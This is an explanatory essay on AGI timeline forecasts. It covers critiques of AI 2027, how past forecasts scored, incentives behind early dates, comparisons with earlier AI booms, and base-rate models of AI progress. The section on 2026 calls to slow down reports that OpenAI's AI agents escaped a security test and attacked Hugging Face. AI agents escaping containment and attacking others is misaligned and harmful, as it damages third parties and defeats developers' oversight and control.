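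When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, his median forecast for AGI was about 2028 and Lifland's was around 2031. They did not claim an even chance of AGI by 2027, but many readers missed this, and the title did not make it clear.

Much of the forecast depends on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. In the 2023 survey by Grace's team, the median researcher gave about even odds to the argument that such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI. In the scenario, a similar step takes less than a year.

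A blogger and physicist known as titotal criticised the mathematics behind the date of the superhuman coder. One version of the model assumed that the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, the total time in months for n doublings is

5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total time can never exceed 50 months, so AI can do tasks of unlimited length by then, whatever length it starts from. Ten doublings take about 33 months and twenty take about 44. If a system that needed ten doublings had started with tasks a thousand times shorter, it would need twenty, which would add only 11 months. At a constant five months per doubling, the extra ten would add 50.

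Some acceleration is a reasonable assumption. A person who can manage a six-month project can usually manage a one-year project without learning many new skills, so later doublings of task length may be easier for AI as well. METR has also measured faster growth since 2024. But if a model gives nearly the same date for very different starting points, that date depends mostly on the assumed acceleration. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and published a new model in December 2025 with later dates.

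In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions for 2025. Progress on the measures they could quantify had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that speed, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027. The grades cover only the early part of the story, where the predictions are closest to ordinary trends. By late 2025 Kokotajlo put AGI at around 2030, and in April 2026 he and Lifland moved their dates earlier again.

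### How the forecasts have scored

It is too early to score most AGI forecasts, but many forecasters also made predictions about events that have since happened. Their most consistent mistake was to underestimate how fast AI would improve on benchmarks.

In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt sponsored a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, compares the results for two benchmarks in June 2022:

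| Benchmark | Best score when the contest began | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH (high-school competition problems) | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH, and Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. He then made his own forecasts for July 2023, which were much more accurate. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th.

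The 2022 AI Impacts survey included 32 specific tasks. A year later, Alexander found that AI had done nine of them, all before the date by which respondents gave an even chance of success. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were too pessimistic, because the earliest even-chance date in the survey was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too optimistic. Eight of the nine results are stronger evidence, because they came before the date by which respondents gave only a 10% chance. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should be done that early. ChatGPT did five of the tasks within about three months of the survey, although respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

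Some of the misses in the 2022 survey show that respondents didn't know the current state of their field. They predicted that a program would beat professional poker players in 2027, but one had already done so in 2019. Alexander also compared the forecasts with those of 2016 and found that the typical predicted date had moved three years later in six years, about halfway between staying fixed and staying the same number of years away.

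The record is more mixed outside benchmarks. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a Metaculus forecasting tournament with cash prizes. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors roughly cancelled out. The forecasters did only slightly better than someone who treated every possible answer as equally likely, and considerably worse than Metaculus forecasters usually do.

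Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI. One question concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and played little part in training language models. Forecasters in another tournament made the opposite mistake about a more relevant quantity, expecting the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. Stanford's AI Index estimated that Google had already spent more than that on Gemini Ultra, which it announced in December 2023.

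More recent forecasters expected fast progress but still sometimes underestimated it. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports on a survey of 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025, a period in which OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had already passed the median earlier forecast for the end of 2025. However, OpenAI ran that test itself, and the version of o3 it released in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

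The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel may be making a similar mistake. On 20 April, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success, by METR's measure, was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2030. Reaching 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, so AI would get there in September 2027 if the length doubled every seven months, or in February 2027 if it doubled every four. The experts must therefore have expected the trend to slow considerably. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, estimating that it could complete tasks of at least 16 hours with 50% success. The task length at 80% success is usually about a fifth of the length at 50%, which suggests at least three hours for Mythos, close to the panel's forecast for December.

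A forecaster can underestimate benchmark scores without placing AGI too late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people in the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group predicted 2025 slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Lifland and the economist Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree mainly about how much high benchmark scores will change AI research and the economy, so both could predict next year's scores correctly and still give AGI dates 20 years apart.

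Matthews draws a stronger conclusion in *The AI people have been right a lot*. As a journalist in 2015, he criticised people for worrying about advanced AI, but he now thinks they have earned more trust than mainstream institutions. His examples include Aschenbrenner, who projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026; the actual total was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. He also cites Cotra, whose forecasts for 2025 were accurate except that AI companies earned much more than she expected.

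Matthews works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded many of these people, and he picked examples that support his case. Musk spoke on the main panel at the 2015 conference Matthews describes, and his forecasts with specific dates have repeatedly failed. Aschenbrenner's investment success is also weak support for his AGI date, because investors can spend $700 billion in the belief that AGI is near, whether or not it is.

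### Who gains from an early date

Belief that AGI is near helps AI companies raise money, since no ordinary software product could justify their spending. It also helps them recruit people who want to work on something historic. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on his forecast soon after publishing it. Under OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, a declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI would have limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that independent experts would have to confirm any such declaration. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

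These incentives are a good reason not to treat a chief executive's date as a neutral estimate. But they don't show that the date is wrong, and company leaders also see new models months before anyone else. Altman's caution is harder to explain as salesmanship. In August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term", although playing down AGI also suited OpenAI that week, because GPT-5 had been poorly received.

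Statements by people with less to gain are a better test. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, believing that this meant giving up most of his family's wealth. He still expected AGI within a few years. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees of three leading laboratories. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

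Former employees are not a random sample either. People who thought AGI was impossible were unlikely to join OpenAI. Palisade also admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, and that most of those who agreed to talk had something to say. Sceptics can have interests too. LeCun founded a company in 2025 to develop his alternative to language models, and it will attract investors more easily if they think language models are a dead end. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting organisations be independent of the companies whose future they predict. That would remove one source of bias, but independent forecasters would still depend on the companies for information about their newest models.

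### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 some company leaders asked for slower progress, which made it harder to argue that they exaggerate for profit. In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a security test and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 took part in the attack. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to develop the most advanced models more slowly and let independent evaluators examine them. Altman, who had already told his staff he was open to slowing down, agreed.

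A company that only wanted to sell the promise of AGI would probably not have done this. But the call also advertises how powerful the models are, and an agreement among the leaders could make it harder for smaller companies to catch up. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought the call did not go far enough. He argued that the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, since any of them could stop on its own.

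OpenAI did hold back some of its own work unilaterally. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer. Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the planned release of a newer version of Astra. These decisions are better evidence of sincere concern than a public statement, though two weeks is short compared with the years at issue in most forecasts.

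Researchers in general were divided over how fast AI should develop. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly and 29% if it continued at its current pace. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Apparently describing the same survey, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop them. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show how much opinion changed after the July attack.

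A serious slowdown would make many of these forecast dates too early, even if the forecasters were right about the technology. Grace's team told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so its HLMI dates mostly leave out this possibility. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for it, but their dates had already moved later by July, before Amodei's call.

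## How this cycle compares with the earlier ones

The most common reason for doubting the current forecasts is that earlier ones failed. Researchers had grounds for hope then too. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics, and one of its proofs was shorter than the book's, according to *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022). The three main cycles compare as follows:

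| | 1956 to about 1973 | About 1980 to 1990 | Since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations behind the hope | Logic Theorist, the perceptron | The expert systems MYCIN and XCON | AlexNet, AlphaGo, ChatGPT |
| Who predicted | A few founders of the field | Edward Feigenbaum, start-ups, governments | Company heads, leading researchers, surveys of thousands |
| Usual horizon | 10 to 25 years for human-level machines | About 10 years for useful specialist programs | 18 years in the latest survey of researchers; 1 to 8 years among company heads |
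| Main source of money | The US military | Large companies, the US and Japanese governments | Technology companies and investors |
| Revenue | Almost none | A few million dollars in 1980, billions by 1988 | Over $100 billion a year at two companies |
| What ended it | Missed forecasts, critical reports, new rules on military funding | Brittle programs, costly maintenance, cheaper ordinary computers | Not over by October 2026 |

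The largest difference is the amount of money. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative cost about $100 million a year, and Japan's ten-year plan about $130 million a year. The $725 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 is roughly 3,000 times as much as both programmes together, or 1,000 times after allowing for a threefold rise in prices. This comparison omits private firms, which also spent heavily on expert systems. But even if they spent ten times as much as the two governments, the 2026 figure would still be almost a hundred times the combined public and private total, after the same allowance for prices.

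Revenue has also grown but is far below spending. In August 2026 The Business Times reported that OpenAI was earning more than $40 billion a year, and Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annual rate at more than $65 billion.

### Do forecasters always say 20 years?

Critics often joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Much of the evidence comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. In about a third of them (34 of the 95), that year was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

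The paper also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. As a result, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but Sarma and colleagues still quoted the original claim in 2026.

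Armstrong then counted again, using four groups:

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

If all predictions of up to 75 years had been spread evenly, about 16% would have fallen between 10 and 25 years. The habit of predicting AGI 10 to 25 years ahead therefore seems real among AGI researchers and futurists, but much weaker among other AI researchers. The groups are small, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

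Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 failed predictions had similar horizons to the rest, and took this as a bad sign for the newer ones. But a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failed group excluded most predictions with long horizons.

They found no support for another popular suspicion, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* puts the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait at −0.017, practically zero.

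### How many people believed the early forecasts?

For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced the famous quotations and read histories of the field instead of counting forecasts. He also asked himself whether he would have believed the forecasts at the time. He concluded that confidence in human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about specialist programs. If he is right, there was only one earlier boom in AGI forecasts, not two.

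Most AI publications of that first period gave no forecast, and the optimists did not persuade everyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy called John Pierce's general picture of computing "almost completely false". Pierce, who was at Bell Labs, answered that he was "not at all converted". When Marvin Minsky bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked whether he would live that long.

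Muehlhauser suspects that he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with doubters such as Pierce after more than 40. He admits that he can't be sure.

His work also weakens the case that forecasters habitually place AGI about 20 years away. He sorted 65 forecasts from an edited version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used. Of these, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people who took part in a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The habit may be limited to a small community rather than shared by AI forecasters in general.

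Other computer scientists were wrong too. In the 1972 survey, 59% expected human-level machines within 50 years, or by 2022. Their forecast was much closer than Simon's or Minsky's, but still too early by most definitions.

### The case for another disappointment

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* that AI keeps going through booms and winters because people misunderstand intelligence. She described four fallacies:

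- People treat success at a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence, which is the first-step fallacy again.
- They assume that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines, and that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines.
- They describe programs with words such as "understand", which suggest abilities that the programs may not have.
- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a computer could have it without a body.

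Drew McDermott, who later warned of an AI winter, complained about the third fallacy in 1976. He suggested that a programmer who had named a routine "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it understood anything.

Mitchell's second fallacy has held up best. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry decades before they could match the best students in a mathematics contest, but machines matched the students first. The fallacy made the forecast for mathematics much too late, so it doesn't always lead to overconfidence. The first fallacy is a weaker objection than it was in 2021, because a single language model can now do a wide range of tasks. The fourth is hard to test under definitions of AGI that leave out physical work.

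The consulting firm Gartner introduced a more general model of booms, the hype cycle, in 1995. Expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as people find practical uses for it. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, explain this shape as the sum of a bell-shaped curve of excitement and a slow, S-shaped curve of improvement in the technology. The total dips because the excitement fades before the technology has improved much.

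Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, were fashionable in the 1990s. A specialist wrote in 1996 that companies not investing in agents might be "committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, he and a colleague wrote that expectations had been too high. AI companies are now promoting agents again, this time built on language models.

Evidence that technologies usually follow the hype cycle is weak. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts since 2000 and found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had passed through the stages roughly as the model predicts. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen merged 16 published charts of AI's history into one curve, which shows the familiar summers and winters. But the charts record impressions, not measurements of money or research, and they are not all independent, since Toosi and colleagues adapted theirs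 from another of the 16.

None of the 16 charts includes the Semantic Web, a plan to let programs reason about the contents of web pages. It attracted much research between 2000 and 2010, a period that the merged curve shows as a winter. Historians also disagree about the dates. Toosi and colleagues say the first winter lasted until the 1980s, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the decade from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Even if the hype cycle were reliable, it would not show that AGI is far away, because it ends in a recovery.

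Sociologists explain more convincingly how booms sustain themselves. Harro van Lente and others who study expectations in science argue that a promise attracts funding, which commits researchers to the promise and makes it look more credible to the next funder. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* about a similar pattern in 1982. When money was hard to get, he said, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

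Sarma and colleagues see a similar circularity today. The companies with the largest investments often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending can't independently confirm those forecasts. A company may also invest without expecting AGI soon, because it would be ruined if a competitor built AGI first.

A forecast can help make itself come true. Gordon Moore's observation in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was growing steadily became a schedule for the industry, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip makers could plan around it because they had a fairly good idea of the work ahead. Armstrong and Sotala call such progress "grind" and contrast it with "insight", such as the unknown idea needed to prove a famous mathematical conjecture. Investors can fund grind with some confidence. If AGI requires a missing insight, they can pay more people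 to look for it, but nobody can schedule the discovery.

### What is different this time

Early AI researchers also believed in a form of scaling. According to Toosi and colleagues, they commonly assumed that faster hardware and more memory would let their programs handle bigger problems. But if a search program has ten possible actions at every step, a tenfold increase in computing power only extends a ten-step plan to eleven steps.

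Recent returns on computation have been much better. At fourfold growth a year, the computation used to train leading models rises tenfold in about 20 months. In that time, METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete grows about 7-fold if it doubles every seven months, or 32-fold if it doubles every four. Better methods account for some of this growth, and the tasks are mostly in software. Still, forecasters in the earlier cycles could extrapolate only how fast computers would become, not what programs could do with the added speed.

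Forecasters also get more feedback now. Armstrong and Sotala argued that experts judge poorly when they never find out whether they were right, as is usual with AGI predictions. People who forecast benchmark scores find out within a year or so and can learn from their mistakes. Sarma and colleagues warn, though, that skill at short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to a question as vague and distant as AGI.

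Unlike the AI of the 1960s, today's AI also has paying customers. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But expert systems had customers too, and their market still collapsed. Users can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. In a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about current models, but it is a good reason not to treat customers' enthusiasm as proof that a tool helps them.

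Forecast dates used to move later as they approached. Between 1962 and 1970, I. J. Good pushed back his date for machines that could design better machines by 16 years. But between 2016 and 2024, the date by which surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving moved 19 years earlier.

Progress that surprised them would have this effect, but growing excitement could too. Nobody can check whether horizons also shrank before the earlier peaks, because Muehlhauser found no survey from before 1972 and none between 1972 and 2005. The latest horizon, 18 years, also falls within the range that Armstrong and Sotala warned about.

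Agreement is broader than it was in the 1960s, when the best-known forecasts came from a few people. Thousands of researchers have now answered the same questions, so a few unusually confident people are less likely to skew the results. But the respondents follow the same research and news, so they could easily make the same errors, and the majority in the 1972 survey was wrong.

### What 70 years of failure prove

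The failures might themselves be evidence. If nobody has built AGI in 70 years, it may seem unlikely that anyone will do so in the next ten. A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the rule of succession, can put a number on this. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and assumes at the start that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all these values, which is 1/(n + 1). After n failures, the chance of m more is therefore

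(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The answer depends almost entirely on what one counts. If one counts years from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, n is 70, and the formula gives 71/81 for the next ten years, which leaves a 12% chance of AGI by 2036. But someone who thinks that only deep learning ever had a chance of working would start in 2012, which makes n 14. The formula then gives 15/25, and the chance of AGI rises to 40%. Someone who counts booms instead of years, with two failures so far, gets a 25% chance for the third.

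Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argues that the main problem is Laplace's starting assumption. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is far more optimistic than even Simon was. Davidson's model lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/X. In its simplest form, the chance of AGI in the next m years, after n failures, is

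m / (X − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. Davidson looked at other ambitious technologies that scientists had seriously tried to build, and at inventions that had transformed work, and judged that X should be between 100 and 1,000. For the ten years to 2036, the formula gives these results:

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
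| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The starting date hardly matters when the first-year chance is low. Someone who expected AGI to take about 300 years would learn little from 70 years of failure. The estimates in the lower rows are small because the assumed first-year chance is low, not because of the failures. However, someone who starts in 2012 because deep learning looks promising would probably also choose a higher first-year chance, which would raise the estimate again.

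Years may also be the wrong unit for counting trials, since AI research now uses far more people and computers than it did in 1956. When Davidson defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total work of AI researchers, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he used computation instead, the estimate was 15%. Both quantities were growing so quickly that he expected many more trials by 2036. Combining several versions gave him 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

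Davidson published these figures in March 2021 and deliberately did not take into account what AI systems can do. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the model, objected that research has no clear "first trial" that anyone could give a sensible probability. This is a fair criticism of the exact numbers. The model is more useful for showing that past failure alone is weak evidence that AGI is still far away. Anyone who gives AGI only a 1% chance in the next decade needs another reason, such as an argument that neural networks lack something essential.

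### A financial fall and a technical one

A boom can end because investors stop funding it or because the technology stops improving, and these don't have to happen together. Internet companies' share prices collapsed between 2000 and 2002, but the number of internet users kept growing. Neural network research had little funding or prestige around then, but a few groups kept improving the networks. AI had both problems in the late 1980s, when the makers of its specialized workstations were failing and expert systems remained brittle.

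A financial fall is easy to imagine now. If the equipment that companies buy for $725 billion lasts five years, it has to bring in $145 billion a year just to cover its purchase price. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $105 billion a year, and they had many other costs. The comparison is rough because the data centres also serve other customers and revenue is growing fast. But the companies expect to buy more equipment next year too, so revenue has to keep growing for the investment to pay off.

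A fall in investment could delay AGI by many years even if the methods still worked, because the computation available for training would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper. Forecasts of AGI in the early 2030s could then be wrong because forecasters overestimated investment rather than what neural networks can learn.

In a technical failure, by contrast, companies would train much larger models, or give them much more time to reason, and find hardly any improvement on new tasks. That would be strong evidence for the views of critics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun. A fall in share prices would not be, and neither would a deliberate slowdown of the kind that some company leaders called for in September 2026. Such a slowdown would have no parallel in the earlier cycles.
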